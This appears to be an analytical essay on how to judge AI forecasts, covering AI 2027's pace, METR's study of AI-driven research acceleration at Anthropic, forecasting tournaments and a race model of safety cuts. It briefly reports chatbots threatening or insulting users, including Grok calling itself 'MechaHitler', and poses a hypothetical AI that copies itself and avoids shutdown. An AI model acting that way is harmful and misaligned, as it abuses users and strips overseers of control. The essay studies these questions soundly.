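In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Partly because of this calculation, Kokotajlo's median forecast was now November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

Some of the improvement since February was real. Company revenues had kept growing, and the value of the leading company, which had been at 44% of the predicted pace in February, had roughly caught up within a few months. But the group had also changed its list of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where AI had been far behind, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where progress had mostly kept up. It also began to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. The two headline figures don't show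 how much of the rise came from faster progress and how much from the changed list.

Kokotajlo was struck that three other methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive, based on coding tasks, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed its existing views, and that Lifland had looked at one simplified model's results before setting his own inputs.

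### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important evidence so far came on 5 November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was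 confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One way to get close to that figure is to treat the 80% as a share of a multiplicative effect, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 into 1.2 and 2.4.

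The speed-up of 1.7 compares Anthropic with its own past, so it is different from a pace multiplier, which compares actual progress with the scenario. The group estimates that Anthropic reached this level of acceleration about five months earlier than it occurs in AI 2027. If it occurs in April 2027, 24 months into the story, and Anthropic reached it after 19 months, the multiplier for this item is 24/19, or about 1.3. In February, the closely related item on uplift had the worst grade on the list.

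A figure of 1.7 for overall progress is also more impressive than it sounds, because research on software has to speed up by more than that if computing power keeps contributing at the old rate. If better software and more computing power had each supplied half of earlier progress, research on software would have to go 2.4 times as fast.

The result surprised the team that wrote the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. They had moved away from the scenario on this point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December update, had predicted full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

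After METR's report, all the authors expected AI to become able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the replacement of researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also went back to their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new result, which gave a median of February 2027. I would put little weight on that date. If a model gave an outcome a 4% chance and the outcome happened, the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that matched could share its mistakes. The authors had several hypotheses about what went wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions, and they warned that they had published in a hurry.

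### How far to trust the result

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

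Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also listed weaknesses in the evidence it could publish. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on real work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

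METR also has some ties to AI companies, which give it access and free use of their models but do not pay it. Still, it disagreed with Anthropic's public risk report in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez describes another reading of the test scores, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After accounting for that jump, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3, and the scenario's five-month lag behind reality might disappear. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that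 the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. That may be true, but readers would have to give weight to evidence they can't see. A check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli is more useful to them because it used public data. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam objects that none of these measures describes ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on real research tasks inside their companies. Naam calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for badly specified tasks. The original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high on this measure, and the gap between the forecast and OpenAI's results grew from June to October.

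A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated for the benchmark version in the spring, AI would close the gap in a little over two years. If it doubled once a year, the gap would not close until 2033. The scenario's authors knew that benchmark tasks would be easier than real ones, but METR had estimated a difference of at most about tenfold.

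Naam's data and METR's conclusion can both be right. METR found that Anthropic's researchers were mainly using AI as an assistant, and a researcher who hands out hundreds of short tasks can get much more done even if AI fails at most long ones. One researcher told METR that colleagues found promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. But AI 2027 goes beyond faster researchers to AI that can run the research, and Naam's measure is more relevant to that step. Anthropic's own figures give the scenario more support. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. Neither company's figures cover a long enough period to show where the trend is going.

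### Technical and political predictions

Kokotajlo had published an earlier detailed scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. By 2026 most of its dates had passed, and Collier (2026) went through it with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

The best predictions were about how AI would develop. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 it would be fashionable to run models for longer, in "bureaucracies" of several copies that call on one another and check each other's work, which is close to how AI agents now operate. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026. He also foresaw an American dispute with China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and the restrictions came in 2022. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots, which was, if anything, an underestimate.

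Kokotajlo's largest miss was about politics. In the 2021 story, AI-written propaganda spreads from 2024, censorship becomes more effective, and by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate internet services. He had assumed technology companies would keep favouring the left and conservatives would build alternatives. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or moved towards Trump. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all were late and the shortage got worse.

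*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows a similar pattern. A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after publication, covers eight of its predictions:

| Prediction | Grade after two years |
|---|---|
| Models outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms improve at a steady rapid rate | On track |
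| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open-source AI fades and American companies keep a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The American government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

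The three successful predictions are all about technology or money. The clear failure matters most for strategy, because Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets as a source of lasting power. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were three to six months behind the best American ones.

AI 2027 has the same kind of errors. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among American companies was at most two months by early 2026. In the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI companies and makes chips a high priority. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that this did not seem to have happened. The technical prediction in the same section, that Chinese models would be about six months behind, was nearly right, since the actual gap was seven months.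 The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

Technical forecasts have an advantage because forecasters can extend a trend or ask what engineers would obviously try next, which is how Kokotajlo says he got agents right. He had no similar way to predict that Musk would buy Twitter. But technical forecasts don't always do better. The political prediction of chip restrictions came true early, while the industrial prediction about chip factories failed. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from AI 2027 found that those about security and government did better than those about raw ability. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, found thousands of unknown software flaws roughly a year before the scenario's AI was due to have such skills. That example is as much about what AI can do as about politics, so the tracker's result depends partly on how it sorts the predictions.

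Pace multipliers make little sense for many political predictions. A benchmark score can be 65% of the way to its target, but China's government has either decided to combine its AI companies or it hasn't. If it hasn't by the predicted date, the decision may be late or may never happen.

The date of "China Wakes Up" is also a problem, because the strategic claim behind it is that a government will act once AI reaches a certain level. If AI is behind schedule, the government's reaction should be late as well. Mid-2026 is about 15 months into the story, which would take 20 months at 0.75 times the scenario's pace. The reaction was not due until December 2026, so calling it a miss in August was harsh. But a supporter who keeps moving the deadline can protect the claim forever. A better scenario would tie the political event to a technical one, for example by predicting that China will combine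 its companies within six months of an American model reaching a specified score. Then a grader could test the political claim even if the technology arrives early or late.

### Self-grading, vague wording and easy items

Most of the best-known grades for AI 2027 come from its own authors. They chose which statements counted as predictions, which measurements to use and how to average them. In February, those choices alone could have moved the projected date of superintelligence from November 2029 to June 2028. Kokotajlo has replied that he and his colleagues were "pretty harsh" on themselves over uplift, and their preference for the lower average supports this, but they could still have been lenient elsewhere. An outside grader would also have to make choices, but would have less to gain from them.

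The dispute about public interest in AI shows how self-grading can go wrong even when the authors are honest. The survey they had chosen showed no increase in interest, but AI seemed to them to be attracting much more attention, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the authors were judging by the people around them, who are unusually interested in AI. One author agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. He also suggested leaving the item out when estimating AI's pace, because models improve at the same speed whether or not the public notices. He is right about the pace, but the item should still count as a failure in a separate grade for social predictions.

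Other statements were too vague to grade with confidence. The scenario says companies "frequently" update their models in late 2025. The authors marked this as correct because new releases had become more common, but one reader gave it a B because he had taken it to mean retraining every day or week. The scenario also predicts no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without provocation. In July 2025, Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limits the prediction to incidents that users had not encouraged, but this did not settle the grade, because Grok's behaviour was only partly a response to users.

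Easy claims, like vague ones, complicate grading, because they can raise a scenario's score without showing much foresight. AI 2027 describes at length how companies train models to follow a written specification. The authors noted that this was already true when they published the scenario and that it had been an easy prediction. A grader should leave such items out, or compare the scenario's score with that of a simple forecast, such as "next year will be like this one", on the same list.

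The success rate also depends on which predictions are counted. In the independent tracker, 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show signs or could not yet be tested. The scenario's success rate is 51% if all predictions count, or 87% if only those with a clear grade do. The 87% figure is misleading because it leaves out most of the predictions about 2027, which are the hardest.

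The Aschenbrenner scorecard deals with some of these problems by stating what would change each grade. For example, the grader read the essay's prediction about secret models broadly, as a careful reader would have in 2024, because the essay's policy advice depends on that reading. Someone could argue for a narrower reading, that only the very best models would stay secret, which is still true. The grader promised to reopen the question if the gap between open and secret models exceeds about 18 months for two generations in a row, and critics can dispute that rule before they know which side it will help.

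### Correlated items and wrong reasons

The predictions in a scenario are rarely independent. If AI improves quickly, benchmark scores rise, companies earn more, investors value them more highly and developers buy more chips. When *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The fifteen predictions that the AI Futures Project graded in February would be worth about four independent ones if the correlation was 0.2, and about two if it was 0.5. This also applies to the group's November forecasts. Several of its methods extrapolate from Anthropic's data or reports by Anthropic's staff, so the fact that they mostly point to late 2027 is less impressive than it would be if they had separate sources.

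Predictions can also come true for the wrong reasons. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected capable agents by 2025, and they arrived on time. But in his story developers create them by training language models to play games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. Real developers trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. Kokotajlo called that part of his story "totally wrong". He had also imagined assistants that play video games with their users, and now thinks he should have worked out how much that would cost and how little companies would earn from it.

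He still deserves credit as a forecaster for seeing early that models that predict text could become agents, but their arrival does not support his theory of how it would happen. The theory often matters more for a strategic claim, since a government acting on his theory in 2021 to slow down agents might have restricted research on games and achieved nothing.

Kokotajlo thinks writing scenarios is useful regardless of how well they score. He calls them a complement to ordinary forecasts with dates and probabilities. Writing out each step can show that an idea he had dismissed is plausible, or that one he believed has plot holes. It also raises questions nobody had asked. He started thinking about how chatbots would talk about their own feelings, and how companies would train them to do so, only because he had reached that part of the story. These are good reasons to write a scenario, but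 they don't show how likely it is.

When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should raise her confidence in AI 2027, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years than his earlier forecasting did but more technological change. A reader of Second Thoughts argued that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which AI keeps improving much as before until early 2027, and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story do little to support the second, because someone who expects steady progress would have made many of the same early predictions as someone who expects an explosion.

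In his reply to the essay, Lifland wrote that evidence would distinguish the two views well before the most dramatic events, though people would need to look for it carefully. METR's study is the best example so far, because it concerns AI speeding up its own development, the mechanism that connects the two stories. If AI did make progress 1.7 times as fast by October 2026, that would surprise someone who expected steady progress much more than another year of rising benchmark scores would. The scenario also requires the speed-up to keep growing as each model helps to build the next. If METR or another group with similar access finds that progress at the end of 2027 is still only about twice as fast as before October 2025, the feedback will have been far weaker than the scenario requires, even if every earlier date was right.

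## Using short-term accuracy to judge long-term claims

Readers of AI 2027 will soon know how accurate it was, but forecasts about 2100 need another test. One option is to find the people who most accurately forecast recent events and ask what they expect by 2100.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the largest attempt to find out whether short-term accuracy can be used to judge long-term claims. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The participants debated their forecasts online and could earn money for persuading one another.

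According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds after months of argument.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Both groups had expected much less from AI, as the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred show:

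| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models caused all four, so it is safer to count them as one result with a ratio of about 3.

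Climate technology improved less than both groups expected, and the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

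Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups, with the most and least accurate only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

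The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. This undermines the common argument that we should accept superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI because they have the best record. In this tournament their record was no better than the experts', and the most accurate individuals did not lean towards either group's view of the risk.

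The result is consistent with forecasting skill being useful for long-term questions, because scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, and the true correlation between skill and a low estimate of risk was 0.3. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 169 people.

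The long-term estimates are noisy too. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who were giving the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

A bigger problem is that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, so we can learn little from the accuracy of those answers about which group is right about the long-term risk.

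The tournament's headline figures are also less representative of experts in general than they appear. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about where AI would be a year later. They were mostly recruits from its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

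| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
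| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but revenue was nearly twice as high as they expected and public concern was less than a third as high. Those who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. As in the XPT, near-term accuracy did not show which group was right about the longer term.

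The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, and even she expected revenue of only about $17 billion. For 2026, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She scored these predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had already finished a Pokémon game in roughly the time a ten-year-old would take and earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It clearly could not organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra wasn't sure it could manage a child's birthday party. She judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

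In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of AI systems. She did not automatically raise those figures after the August scores. That was reasonable, because early success at Pokémon is weak evidence that AI can run a laboratory, and even weaker evidence about whether people could shut it down.

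The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Benjamin Todd, a writer and panel member, used some of its questions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a wider review of 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

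The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

### Do the errors run one way?

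Most of these forecasters underestimated AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts reply that AI's abilities all improve together, so the many misses amount to one big mistake of a kind that even good forecasters sometimes make. These experts expect later errors to be more balanced.

That is a fair point about the four AI questions in the XPT, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress again since. The expert panel did so in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. If each forecast were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, there would be a one in eight chance of three in a row being too slow, so the pattern is suggestive but hardly conclusive.

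Todd attributes the forecasting errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI progress stayed on the new one. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when the rate has changed.

Enough AI forecasts have been accurate or too fast that nobody should simply speed them all up. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, and the AI 2027 scenario was also too fast overall. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an earlier survey in which 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Naam argues that benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on ordinary work.

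On social consequences, forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, but most of them correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. However, these surveys contain few questions about what governments and companies will do, which is the subject of most strategic claims.

The panel's members have changed their minds only a little. In 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more, so it makes sense that they moved further.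 Experts still put the arrival of AGI around 2050.

The panel will decide whether AGI has arrived by asking its own members, so a member's forecast of AGI's arrival is partly a prediction about colleagues' opinions, as in reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had mishandled a question of this kind.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

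Superforecasters have mostly proved their skill on questions that resolve within a year or so. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. The study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

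There is much less evidence about forecasting skill over decades. The best comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

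Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than the others on nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew over time about 2.5 times as fast on border questions as on nuclear questions.

The nuclear result refutes the claim that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it doesn't establish much more. The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and 65% of all forecasts were zero.

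A question about nuclear war more closely resembles the problem with AI. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the average chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, while the others put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same figures, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better short-term score didn't help anyone choose between the long-term estimates.

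One event could also have reversed the ranking, because forecasters who dismiss a rare danger score well until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73.

Researchers have also scored futurists, with very different results. For Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), a research firm collected predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of their predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky had picked writers famous for their stories rather than their foresight. He thinks AI could make this the most important century in history, and he argued that careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously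 because these writers' casual guesses did this well.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu came to the opposite conclusion after scoring people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86% for the same list of his predictions. A gap that large suggests that hit rates depend heavily on the grader. They also depend on how hard the predictions were, and Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear standard for judging difficulty. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that old forecasts are often too vague to score.

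Luu found that the worst futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they barely understood, while the better predictors knew their fields deeply. Luu chose the better predictors from memory, which weakens the comparison.

AI is an awkward case for this rule because one big idea, that more computing power produces more capable systems, has worked very well. Cotra's 2020 report used this idea to estimate when AGI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report was right about what would drive progress, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. A forecaster with the right theory can still get the date badly wrong, which matters because many AI strategies depend on it.

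### Linking near questions to distant ones

A better test than general accuracy would use near-term questions that bear directly on the long-term claim. Forecasters estimate how likely a near-term event is, then estimate the long-term risk if it happens and if it doesn't. The most useful events are ones that two camps expect to turn out differently.

Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They choose this question: by the end of 2030, will independent evaluators find an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down? Their answers are invented:

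| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that evaluators find such a system | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if they do | 29% | 3.4% |
| Risk if they don't | 9% | 0.4% |

Each person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they assign to each condition, must average to their original estimate. This gives 0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × 9% = 25% for the worried forecaster and 0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1% for the sceptic.

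An onlooker who trusts the two forecasters equally starts with a risk estimate of 13%. If evaluators find such a system, the worried forecaster will have given that result four times the probability the sceptic did. The onlooker should then weight the worried forecaster's view at 80% and the sceptic's at 20%, which raises the estimate to 0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × 3.4%, or about 24%. If evaluators find nothing, the weights reverse and the estimate falls to 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 0.4%, or about 2%.

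The question is informative largely because the two forecasters expect different answers. If they had both given a 50% chance of finding such a system, the answer wouldn't help the onlooker decide whom to trust. The expected gap between their estimates would also stay at 24 percentage points, because each person's conditional forecasts average to that person's original estimate.

Good questions of this kind are hard to find. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, looked for them. One of the best was close to the example above. Learning its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The discussions did not narrow the gap much more. The worried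 group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups agreed about more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

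Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were not strong tests of the disagreement. By the participants' own account, then, most of the wrong forecasts in Todd's review should hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. That is plausible for someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control, but less so for someone who was unworried mainly because they thought dangerous systems were centuries away.

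AI systems may eventually make conditional forecasting cheaper, because they can answer thousands of conditional questions at little cost. By July 2026 they had matched superforecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed to check whether a system has predicted the effect of that decision or only a coincidence.

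People can also refuse to change their minds as they said they would. A sceptic who promised to move from 1% to 3.4% might decide in 2030 that the evaluators' test was flawed. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want rival camps to agree in advance on the questions and on how much each answer should change their views, and to stake their reputations on keeping to that agreement. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will resolve in 2030, along with the next group from the XPT. One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

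## Testing the claim that competition makes developers cut safety

Researchers can already test the claim that competition makes AI developers cut safety, because developers publish their safety policies and revise them in public. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the claim into a mathematical model, which helps to show when competition should lead to cuts.

### The race as a model

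In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

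Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Cutting safety stops paying when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

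*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but the results are easy to compare. The first row below is the starting case, and each later row changes one number in it:

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
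|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ both reduce the risk. A higher μ makes capability count for more, so a team gains less by skipping precautions. Extra teams usually add to the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, with μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams skip precautions and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

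Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

The zeros in the table show that competition need not lead to any cuts, even in this model. The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down, and that skipping them hurts a team only if the team causes a disaster. The model can't show that either assumption holds for AI companies, whose customers may care about safety.

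### How safer technology can make a race riskier

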